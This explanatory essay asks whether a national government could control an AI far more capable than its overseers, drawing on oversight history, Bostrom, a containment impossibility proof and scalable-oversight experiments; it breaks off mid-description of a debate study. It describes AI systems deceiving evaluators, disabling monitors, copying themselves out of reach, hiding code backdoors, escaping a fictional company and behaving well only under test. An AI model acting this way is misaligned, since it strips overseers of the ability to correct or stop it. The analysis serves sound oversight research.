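# Could a national government keep control of an AI system much more capable than its overseers?

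## What it would mean for a government to control a more capable AI

The control problem is how people could direct, restrain or stop an AI system that is more capable than they are. Computer scientists and philosophers have mostly asked this about the people who build such a system. A national government is in a different position because it rarely trains AI models itself, holds legal powers that no company has, and has to deal with systems from other countries as well as its own. The United States is the main case, because the companies with the strongest public models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) are all American.

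As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. No AI yet beats the best humans at nearly everything. In "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

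### The right to command and the ability to control

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A government could lose control of a system well short of that. The important measure is the capability gap, meaning how far a system exceeds its overseers at tasks that bear on controlling it, such as finding flaws in software, concealing its actions or persuading an official. A system could far exceed its overseers at these tasks and still be bad at many others.

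Control is the practical ability to direct, restrain, correct or stop a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to produce, uses much the same definition, which includes halting the system. Oversight is narrower. It means watching and checking what a system does so that someone can exercise control when needed. For example, an inspector who reads every log but cannot switch anything off has oversight but not control.

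Alignment concerns whether the system's goals match what its developers or overseers intend. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, separates the question of whether humans could contain or deactivate a system from the question of whether its goals would stay consistent with human values. A well-aligned system would seldom need stopping, and good enough controls might limit the harm from a badly aligned one. Governments face a further problem, because a model can match its developer's intentions very closely and still work against the state's.

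Governments usually think of control in terms of law. A legislature passes a statute, an agency orders a company to withdraw a model, and a court fines the company if it refuses. These are rights to command, and *From Slaves to Synths?* points out that licensing, liability and sanctions presume that the state can compel obedience. It usually can compel a company, because companies have bank accounts, offices, and directors who want to avoid prison. An AI system has none of these, so a legal order affects it only through people who are able to carry the order out.

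*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how safeguards might fail, sets four conditions for any human reviewer. Reviewers need evidence they can understand, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene, and a working way to change what happens next. Without these, approval is mostly a formality. An official who has to approve ten thousand actions an hour, for example, has almost no control, even with full authority. A statute can grant authority, require evidence and impose delays, but it cannot make the evidence understandable or guarantee that the off switch works.

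That example is plausible for AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or using websites with little human direction. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes meaningful oversight as the ability to monitor agents in real time and override them, and finds that this is hard to achieve when agents work at superhuman speed and interact with other agents. Tight permissions and automatic checks can keep most of their activity within limits that people can assess, and leave the consequential decisions to people. Sienicki and Sienicki do not conclude from the difficulty of oversight that a person must look at every step.

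### Wiener, Good and Bostrom

The worry about speed predates most AI research. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), starting from checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He allowed that humans might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but he worried that they might understand it long after it mattered.

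Wiener's argument requires only that the machine be much faster than people, not cleverer overall. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. He compared the machine's operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because his limbs send back no signal about their position. An operator with a working off switch but no timely information has the same problem, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

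Wiener also considered a machine trained to fight a nuclear war. Its programmers would have to train it on war games because they could not use real nuclear wars, and if the scoring did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might get a winning score at the cost of national survival. He advised that when people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into it is the one they really desire. Researchers now call this alignment. He also doubted that a servant could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, noting that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters.

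Five years later the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

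This condition is awkward because the overseers must learn from the machine how to control it, but can trust what they learn only if they already know that the machine is docile. Good nonetheless opened the abstract of his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Researchers today try to address the difficulty with scalable oversight, in which less capable systems oversee more capable ones, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the main approaches might not extend to superhuman systems.

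The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its present form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using an idea from economics. When one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), the agent often has different interests and knows things the principal does not. For example, a homebuyer who hires someone to view houses cannot easily tell how many the agent saw. John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes two such relationships in any project to build a superintelligence. Sponsors, who may be governments, have to get the engineers to build what the sponsors want. The engineers then have to get the AI to do what the engineers want, even after it passes some threshold of competence. Bostrom used the term "control problem" only for the second relationship.

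Bostrom regarded the sponsors' difficulty with the engineers as fairly ordinary. Governments have long delegated to human experts who know more than they do. However, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the differences in capability within existing institutions as bounded, and the difference from a superintelligence as radical. Bostrom divided methods for controlling the AI into two kinds, those that limit what it can do and those that shape what it is motivated to do. Either kind would have to be in place before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too powerful for anyone to constrain.

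Even if the developers reported everything to the government and obeyed its every order, the government would have only as much control over the AI as they do. If they have none, their obedience would not give the government any, though it might get an honest warning.

*Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes two readers who thought he had made controlling the AI look harder than it is. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book mostly favourably, wanted more thought given to cutting the machine's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. Kevin Kelly called the whole matter an engineering problem, since people who regret an AI's decisions will change its algorithms. Both objections have force when the machine sits in one known building and its faults are visible. But they assume that people notice in time and can get at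 the system, and Wiener had doubted both. In the discussion below the notes, a political scientist objected to the habit of asking what "we" should do with AI. Even a single country has several security agencies that keep secrets from one another and compete for jurisdiction and funding, so the sponsor in Bostrom's scheme may not be a single party.

### Three positions a state can be in

A state can run a powerful AI system itself, in which case it commands the data centre and the staff and holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A state can instead regulate a company that runs the system. Or it may have to respond to a system that nobody controls, whoever built it.

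In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Yoshua Bengio argues that governments need substantial visibility into frontier AI development and control over it, and that regulation may not be strong enough. He considers nationalisation unlikely, but raises the possibility of partnerships in which companies work under a secured government umbrella, an arrangement between regulating AI development and running it directly. He also warns that a rogue AI could emerge at home or abroad, through carelessness or by someone's intent.

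Success in one position does not carry over to the others. Suppose the US government trains a system in its own guarded data centre, keeps the only copy of the weights and can cut the power at any moment. It controls that system well. A year later, a foreign company loses track of a comparable system, which has copied itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries. The guards, chain of command and power switch worked because the first system was in a place the government commanded. They can't contain the second, so the outcome depends on foreign governments, cloud companies and whether anyone can find all the copies.

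The regulator's skills do not transfer easily either. An agency that could make any company withdraw a model within the hour would have great power over companies, but it might not know how to run such a model safely. If all its information came from the company, it might also not know when to order a withdrawal.

### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for severe cases, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A system that does something alarming but is brought back under control within hours does not qualify. They divide the severe cases into active and passive loss of control.

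In active loss of control, an AI system acts to undermine the people or institutions meant to control it, for example by disabling a monitor, deceiving its evaluators or copying itself out of reach. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require three conditions together. The system must be capable enough to undermine control. It must be inclined to do so, either because its goals are misaligned or because somebody instructed it to. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. Of the three, a government can influence deployment most directly. It can keep an AI system off the power grid, for example, without understanding the system's goals.

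Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to bring about such a scenario. They estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, but that estimate has quickly become outdated.

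Passive loss of control occurs when people rely on AI so widely, for decisions or other important functions of society, that human control erodes, even if no system misbehaves. For example, a minister might still sign off on recommendations when nobody in the ministry can judge whether they are good or do the work without the system. Delegation alone does not amount to this kind of loss because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The test for a government is therefore whether it could still take the work back.

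The two kinds of loss call for different defences. An off switch is an obvious precaution against a system that resists its overseers, but it is little help to a government that dares not use it because shutting the system down would also stop tax collection or air defence.

### The capability-control gap

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a compact way to write the whole problem down:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

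C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of an AI system at time t in a particular deployment. C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what the system does. The capability-control gap, G(t), is C_AI(t) minus C_control(t), so it grows if capability increases faster than the capacity for control.

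Sienicki and Sienicki warn against reading a rising G as proof that control is being lost. One reason is that nobody has a common scale for measuring capability and control, so the subtraction is conceptual shorthand. The other is that even with perfect measurements, the direction of change in G would not show whether safeguards are adequate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards are adequate as long as G stays below zero. If capability goes from 4 to 7 while control goes from 10 to 11, G rises from −6 to −4, and the safeguards are still adequate. If capability goes from 14 to 16 while control goes from 11 to 14, G falls from 3 to 2, and they are still inadequate.

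A single score for control can also hide a weakness. Better monitoring raises the score, but it does not help if the system can escape through a route that nobody monitors. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore expect a practical assessment to keep separate requirements for separate ways of failing. They also raise a concern about timing, similar to Wiener's, that capabilities may change faster than people can assess the changes and respond. This does not prove that safeguards have failed, because existing restrictions may cover the change, or the developer can wait before deploying it.

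The notation has another problem when applied to a national government, because C_control adds up what everybody can do. A country might have a high total because one company employs excellent safety engineers, but the government could do almost nothing if that company refused to cooperate or misjudged its own model.

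## How elected governments oversee experts who know more than they do

Legislatures and ministers direct central banks, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, and sometimes dismiss the people who run them, even though few legislators could set an interest rate, run a spy network or design a nuclear warhead. This is the best precedent for thinking that a government could also control an AI system more capable than its officials.

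### Why delegation goes wrong, and what contains it

Delegating work to an agent is risky for the principal when the agent knows more, cannot be watched and has different aims. Suppose a weapons laboratory tells a minister that an ageing warhead needs a ten-year redesign. The scientists know whether that is true and the minister does not, which economists call hidden information. Once she has paid, she cannot see whether they are working on the redesign or on research they enjoy more, which is hidden action. Her ignorance is dangerous because the scientists may also want interesting problems, a larger staff or a reputation among physicists. If they wanted exactly what she wants, they would tell her the truth and do the work.

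A legislature can reduce the danger without becoming expert. It can fund an agency for one purpose and forbid it to spend the money on any other. It can refuse to confirm a director it distrusts, and send auditors to check how the agency spent its money. Courts hear complaints from people an agency has wronged. Rival agencies have reasons to find each other's mistakes. For example, the two United States laboratories that design nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore, review each other's work.

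Somebody still has to notice when an agency goes wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways of doing this. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With "fire alarms", it sets up procedures that let citizens, companies and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, because patrols waste time on work that harms nobody, and that scholars had mistaken this preference for neglect. Alarms also require less expertise from the overseer, since a farmer who loses a subsidy knows that he has lost it even if he can't follow the agency's formula.

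Scholars have disagreed about how well this oversight works. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) described two camps. One expects bureaucrats to use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to giving it away. The other assumes oversight is enough to prevent this. More recently, Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* found that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do.

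Weak overseers can succeed partly because they don't have to catch much. An official who is tempted to break the rules will hold back if

p × L > B

where B is what he would gain, p is the chance that someone catches him and L is what he would then lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would gain $50,000 and that his career, pension and liberty are worth $2 million to him. He will behave if he thinks the chance of being caught is above 2.5%, or one in forty. An overseer who misses 29 violations out of 30 still deters him.

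Central banks are perhaps the most successful case of such oversight. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost attributes this to several checks that work separately. The bank publishes minutes, politicians choose its next governor, and the governor testifies to legislators, who have staff economists to help them. Anyone can also see whether inflation is near its target. If the minutes are unhelpful, the other checks still work.

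### What Congress missed

Congress had a much worse record with the intelligence agencies. It created the CIA in 1947 and left a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees to supervise it. Snider's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history the CIA published in 2008, describes small subcommittees that met in secret, usually without a transcript, and handed documents back to the CIA because they had nowhere to store them. One Senate subcommittee met once in 1956 and not at all in 1957.

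The members of Congress who oversaw the CIA mostly did not want to know more about it. In 1956 Senator Leverett Saltonstall told the Senate that CIA officials were willing to talk, and that the difficulty was "our reluctance, if you will, to seek information and knowledge". The Senate then voted 59–27 against creating a joint intelligence committee with its own professional staff. The CIA's liaison with Congress recalled that "we couldn't get them to sit still and listen". But Congress's auditors stopped trying to audit the agency in 1962 because it would not give them meaningful access. According to The Nation's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability*, Congress considered some 400 bills to improve intelligence oversight between 1947 and 1974, and all failed.

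The difficulty of the subject does not explain this. During the same years a joint committee of Congress oversaw the atomic energy programme, which was at least as technical and also highly secret. The committee had a large professional staff and senior members who made its work their main job, and Snider reports that it was widely respected.

Meanwhile, several agencies were spying on Americans. Most of the details below come from the CIA's *Evolution of Surveillance Policies*, an article by the agency's chief historian.

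| Programme | What it did | Years | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK (National Security Agency and its predecessor) | Copied international telegrams, at its peak 150,000 a month | 1945–75 | Senate investigators followed up a mention in a CIA file |
| Mail opening (CIA) | Opened more than 215,000 letters to and from the Soviet Union | 1952–73 | *New York Times* story, December 1974 |
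| COINTELPRO (FBI) | Disrupted political groups, sometimes with forged documents and anonymous letters | 1956–71 | Burglars took files from an FBI office and gave them to the press |
| Army surveillance | Monitored and infiltrated protest groups | About 1966–71 | A former army intelligence officer wrote a magazine article |
| MHCHAOS (CIA) | Looked for foreign backing behind anti-war protests and indexed 300,000 names | From 1967 | *New York Times* story, December 1974 |

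None of these came to light through the committees responsible for the agencies. The *New York Times* later reported that the CIA had briefed one overseer, Representative Lucien Nedzi, on its own list of possible misdeeds, and that he had done nothing about it.

In January 1975 the Senate set up a special committee under Frank Church to investigate. The committee assigned the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to two staff members with no background in the agency's work. One of them, who also wrote the history above, describes their inquiry in *Unlucky SHAMROCK*.

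Congress's research service could give congressional investigators only one paragraph from a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article. The agency's retired employees complained to them about parking spaces. Its director arranged briefings, but these produced nothing useful.

The Church Committee received the CIA's list of its own possible misdeeds, which the agency's director had ordered employees to compile in 1973. The list mentioned a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams. The NSA stalled until a newspaper leak in August 1975 prompted it to give its side, and even then its briefer did not know how long the programme had run or who had approved it. Louis Tordella, the NSA's retired deputy director, knew, and talked about it for most of a Sunday afternoon. He said that one lower-level manager at a time had run the programme, and that he sometimes heard nothing about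 it for years. Three telegraph companies had supplied the copies for almost thirty years, according to the committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*.

The investigators never had to understand codebreaking. They needed a paper trail, a leak and a retired official who was willing to talk.

The case is weaker evidence that experts disobey elected leaders than it may seem. Church had called the CIA a "rogue elephant", but his committee concluded that it had generally acted on presidential authority. The agency kept secrets from Congress, but it was often obeying the White House. SHAMROCK is more troubling because Tordella did not know whether any president after Truman had heard of it.

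### What changed after 1975

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House created one in 1977, both with their own staff and much better access to records. A 1978 law set up a special court to approve electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States.

Officials still evaded the new committees. In the Iran-contra affair, members of the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to supply Nicaraguan rebels when Congress had forbidden such help. For more than ten months the administration did not tell the committees that it had authorised the CIA's part in the arms sales, and the sales became public only when a Lebanese magazine reported them in November 1986. Congress responded by giving the CIA an independent inspector general in 1989, and in 1998 it created a procedure for employees to report wrongdoing to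 the committees. Between these two reforms, Snider recounts, the CIA failed for about four years to tell the committees of an allegation that one of its Guatemalan sources was involved in an American's death.

Ten months and four years are much better than thirty years, although nobody can count the secrets that have not come out. Non-experts regained a good deal of control once they gave oversight enough staff and attention. But they had decades to discover their mistake, and the agencies did not become much more capable than Congress while it was paying little attention.

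### The argument from cognitive comparability

The investigators could follow what the NSA had done once somebody explained it. Rost argues that theories of government take this ability for granted because they assume what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. To see what happens without it, he imagines giving a superintelligent system a limited public office, such as checking treaty compliance. In this scenario, the system at least tries to do its job, people have a legal right to suspend or dissolve its role, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. He puts this arrangement through six tests.

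Rost starts from the view that power over citizens is legitimate only if they can assess the reasons for it. He distinguishes between hidden reasoning and reasoning that people could not follow even with full access. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. Disclosing the method could have solved that problem, but disclosure would not help with a superintelligence whose advantage lies in thinking in ways that people can't. Citizens might instead judge the system by its record, but it could anticipate and shape the measures they used.

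To be accountable, an institution must be open about what it does, justify its decisions to someone able to judge them, and face penalties. An institution can lack one of these and still have another. For example, a central bank can be secretive even though politicians can replace its governor. Rost expects all three to weaken together under a superintelligence, because each depends on overseers being able to evaluate the system's performance for themselves.

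A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. Rost's human precedent is the Roman dictator, who received full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus resolved his crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost sees a problem with each way of getting a superintelligence to behave like this. If it accepts correction because it shares its overseers' values, the alignment problem is already solved. If it cannot get around its constraints however clever it is, engineers have built something nobody has yet demonstrated. If it is too weak to escape, it is not the kind of system he is asking about. He leaves open the possibility that a system might decide for itself that accepting correction is wise.

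The test of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power goes unused. A slave with a kind master is unfree, for example, because the master could still mistreat him. The European Commission has considerable power over member states, but governments, courts and the European Parliament can contest its decisions. Rost argues that a superintelligence would dominate people simply by being so much more capable, so reforming the institutions around it would not end that domination.

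Subsidiarity means leaving decisions at the lowest level that can handle them. If a government applied this principle to a highly capable AI system, the arrangement would fail gradually. Legislatures would hand over more tasks because the system did them better. In a crisis, the system might exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards. Where the boundary between two fields was unclear, the system could always find a reason to cross it.

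A government is resilient if the rest of it can carry on when one institution fails. A system that did most of the analysis and coordination would be a single point of failure, and its decay might be hard to notice from inside.

Rost classes four of these failures as structural. He thinks better design might fix the failures of subsidiarity and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination need political theory that does not exist yet. He attributes the failures of accountability and corrigibility mainly to the current limits of technology, though he has doubts about that label. Rost imagines a system that holds public authority, whereas a government might only want to use an AI and be able to stop it. Accountability and corrigibility matter most for that purpose, and he thinks engineering might still fix both. Non-domination still matters, because a system able to overpower its overseers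 threatens them whether or not it holds an office.

He also considers the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so he has not rigged them. That is fair, but he defines a "radical" capability gap as one at which overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough to keep these mechanisms working. Their failure is therefore unsurprising. He doesn't establish how large such a gap would have to be, or whether it would open for every task at once.

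### Which tools would still work

In the inequality for the tempted official, a capability gap lowers p, the chance of catching a violation. The absence of human needs separately affects L, because an AI system has no salary or pension to lose and no fear of prison. Developers could perhaps train a system to fear being shut down, but this would be a poor substitute, since it would also give the system a reason to hide its mistakes and resist its overseers.

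Some tools, such as cutting off an AI system's computing power, work even if the system does not fear them. Rost's claim that replacing personnel has no analogue when the agent is not a person seems too strong, because a developer can withdraw a model, restore an earlier version or retrain it. A minister has no such options with a central banker. These measures require access to the machines and a reason to act in time. The replacement must also be free of the original's fault, which is hard to guarantee if the developer trained both models in much the same way.

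How capable an auditor must be depends on what is being audited. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding them took a supercomputer. A legislator can likewise see whether inflation is on target. But an official who takes advice on whether to sign a treaty may have to wait twenty years to find out whether the advice was good, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Overseers of AI have some advantages that Congress never had in overseeing the NSA. They can record everything a system does through the channels they control, and run copies of it through the same situation thousands of times, though a capable system might detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

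Fire alarms are more fragile than they look, because people outside an agency can complain only about harm they notice. Almost everything in the table above reached the public through someone who had worked inside an agency or had got hold of its files. If AI systems took over the work of the couriers, clerks and managers, there would be fewer insiders who might feel guilty and disclose what they knew. Alarms can also distort behaviour. *Accountability Reconsidered* (2023) finds that when others are watching for bad news, politicians may reduce the chance of it even at the voters' expense. An AI system trained to avoid complaints might similarly learn to do harm that nobody complains about.

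### Could rival AI systems supply the missing comparability?

Legislators who oversee a central bank know less economics than the bank does, so they rely on staff economists whose expertise is comparable to the bank's. A government might similarly use one AI system to check another and explain what it finds to officials. Rost accepts that having several superintelligent systems check one another would change his analysis, particularly of resilience and non-domination, but says he studies a single system because it is the simplest case.

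The arrangement at Los Alamos and Livermore works because the two staffs gain from finding each other's errors and report to a government that neither of them controls. Rival AI systems would need similar incentives and independence. If they came from the same developer, or learned from much the same data, they might share blind spots, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they were right. Cooperating with each other might also serve their goals better than reporting honestly. Using a weaker but more trusted system as the checker would reduce this risk, but it would bring back part of the capability gap, and experiments would have to measure how much a weaker checker misses.

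Disagreement between rival experts is useful even to an official who cannot tell which of them is right, because she can refuse to act until one of them produces evidence she can check. This gives her real control when delay does little harm, as is usually the case with a new weapons design. It gives her much less control when two AI systems disagree during a cyberattack, because waiting for evidence may be the most harmful choice available.

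Rivalry between AI systems would not fully answer Pettit's concern either. Two systems may keep each other from having unchecked power, but people would be safe only as long as the systems remained rivals. To be free in Pettit's sense, people would need some way to enforce that rivalry themselves.

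## Tests of whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

A government that used a weaker but more trusted AI system to check a stronger one would need to know how often the checker fails. Experiments with today's models partly answer this. An older mathematical result is relevant to whether any checker could be perfect.

### The proof that no checker works on every program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that strict containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their argument rests on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will stop or run forever. Many cases are easy. A program that counts down from ten stops, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. But in the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed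 that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program.

No procedure can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then loops forever if the procedure predicts it will stop, and stops if the procedure predicts it will run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect detector of harm would also solve the halting problem:

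1. Assume that a procedure called Harm always reports correctly whether a program, run on a given input, will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anybody by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
4. HaltHarm causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
5. Running Harm on HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. T could be any program at all, so this would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

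For example, a program could search for an odd perfect number and open a dam's floodgates if it finds one. (A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, equals the sum of its smaller divisors.) To tell whether this program is dangerous, a checker would first have to determine whether any odd perfect number exists.

To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program that a computer can run, and that its input is the state of the world, which may be arbitrarily complex. They call the machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need a procedure that can decide whether any given program will cause harm, and no such procedure can exist.

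### What an overseer can still do

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is also pessimistic about confining powerful AI, points out that the proof shows only that no single method works on every program. People can still settle particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as they can before stopping. When they wrote, there were about 40 programs with only five internal states that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining five-state case, and a computer checked the proof.

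For a government, the more important gap is in the definition of "containable", which requires a strategy that stops every harmful program and runs every harmless one. An overseer who can answer "I don't know", and who refuses to run programs in that category, does not need the impossible procedure. Refusing every program would be safe but useless. A better strategy is to approve the programs the overseer can verify and refuse the rest, including some that would have done no harm. Drug regulators already work this way, since they can keep a medicine off the market without proving that it is dangerous.

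Alfonseca and colleagues expected this kind of objection. They replied that methods for proving that a program is correct apply only to highly restricted programs and inputs, while a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors and would take the whole world as its input. If they are right, a government that refuses whatever it cannot verify may have to give up most of what it wanted the system for. That would be a serious loss, but it is different from being unable to contain the system.

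The theorem also has little to do with the capability gap. It applies equally when the checker is more capable than the program's author, and it applies to ordinary software such as phone apps. People run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, confident for practical purposes that these will not start a nuclear war. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. They accept that computability theory cannot answer that question.

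### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap grows. They set up games between two kinds of player, both AI models. The Houdini tries to evade oversight, and the Guard, typically the less capable of the two, tries to prevent this. They rated the players with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to predict results. A player who is d points weaker than the opponent can expect to score

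expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

This comes to 50% if d is 0, and to 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, if d is 400. Each further 400 points divides the weaker side's odds by ten, so at 800 points it can expect about 1%.

General ability does not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and calculated separate ratings for it as Guard and as Houdini. They expected skill to stay flat until general ability reached some minimum, then rise, then level off. A toddler, for example, has no chance at chess, and even a superintelligence could only draw at noughts and crosses against anyone who plays properly.

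"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested how models' performance changes with their general intelligence, using a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then always brings the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21 cannot lose. Once models had found this strategy, further intelligence gave them no benefit. Oversight would be easier if the tasks that matter for control also had a ceiling, and the overseer could reach it.

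They then ran four games meant to resemble real oversight. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the overseen system is 400 points stronger than its overseer in general ability.

| Game | Houdini's aim | Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers and eliminate them | As the villagers, identify the impostor and vote it out | 13.5% |
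| Debate | Persuade a judge to accept an assigned answer | As the judge, pick the correct answer after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | Detect the flaw by inspecting the code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | As the company's monitor, prevent the escape | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% represents almost no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes debate as having the highest success rate of the four games, but in the other three, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

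The other figures are also less reliable than they look, because none of the games had a 400-point gap between players. The models in the experiments had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results and extended them, assuming that skill would not level off. In the actual Backdoor Code games, even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. Stronger models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect than the ones weaker models wrote.

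In Wargames, another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. Stronger Houdinis escaped about as often as weaker ones, perhaps because they all used similar strategies. The 9.4% estimate therefore reflects how hard the game is for a weak Guard more than any greater skill at escaping in stronger systems. The game also tested only whether the AI could describe an escape in a story, which is very different from carrying one out.

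The experiments ended in April 2025, when the strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o, so the exact percentages may not apply to the models of December 2026. Engels and colleagues' advice on designing oversight is likely to last longer. They recommend tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and benefits more from extra intelligence than the evader does. For instance, a monitor that may block any action the AI cannot justify has an easier task than one that must prove wrongdoing before intervening.

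### Chains of overseers

If a direct check across a wide gap is hopeless, a trusted system might instead check one that is only slightly stronger. Once that system has passed, it could check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every link has to hold, so the probabilities multiply. Four links that each succeed 90% of the time give

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each of the four links would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

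Shorter steps make each check easier but add more chances to fail. Which effect is larger depends on whether the overseer has an advantage when the two sides are equally capable. In an even game, where general ability converts fully into skill, a single check on a system 400 points stronger succeeds about 9% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each check succeeds 36% of the time, but all four succeed less than 2% of the time, so the chain is less reliable than the single check.

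The result is different if the overseer has the easier job. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this advantage is worth 600 points and the target system is 800 points stronger. In a direct check, the overseer is 200 points short and succeeds 24% of the time. In a chain of four steps, each overseer checks a system only 200 points stronger, so the advantage puts it 400 points ahead. Each check then succeeds 91% of the time, and all four succeed 68% of the time. The chain is much more reliable than the direct check, but it still fails about one time in three, which a government would hardly accept for anything dangerous.

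Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the links succeed or fail independently. If the same circumstances would defeat all four overseers, a chain of links that each succeed 90% of the time might itself succeed nearly 90% of the time. But if a slight fault in one overseer makes it worse at judging its successor, faults could accumulate and the chain could succeed much less than 66% of the time.

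A government would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If every round carries a probability p of losing control permanently, the chance of still having control after n rounds is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and there is one round a month, that chance falls to one half after about five years and nine months. Engels and colleagues note that AI lacks such estimates, unlike nuclear power, for which they cite an American standard of less than one chance in 10,000 of core damage per year.

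### Debates with human judges

AI models played every role in those games, but in a government the overseers would include human ministers and legislators. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 human participants. The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant first chose between a true and a false statement. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite sides, and the participant chose again.

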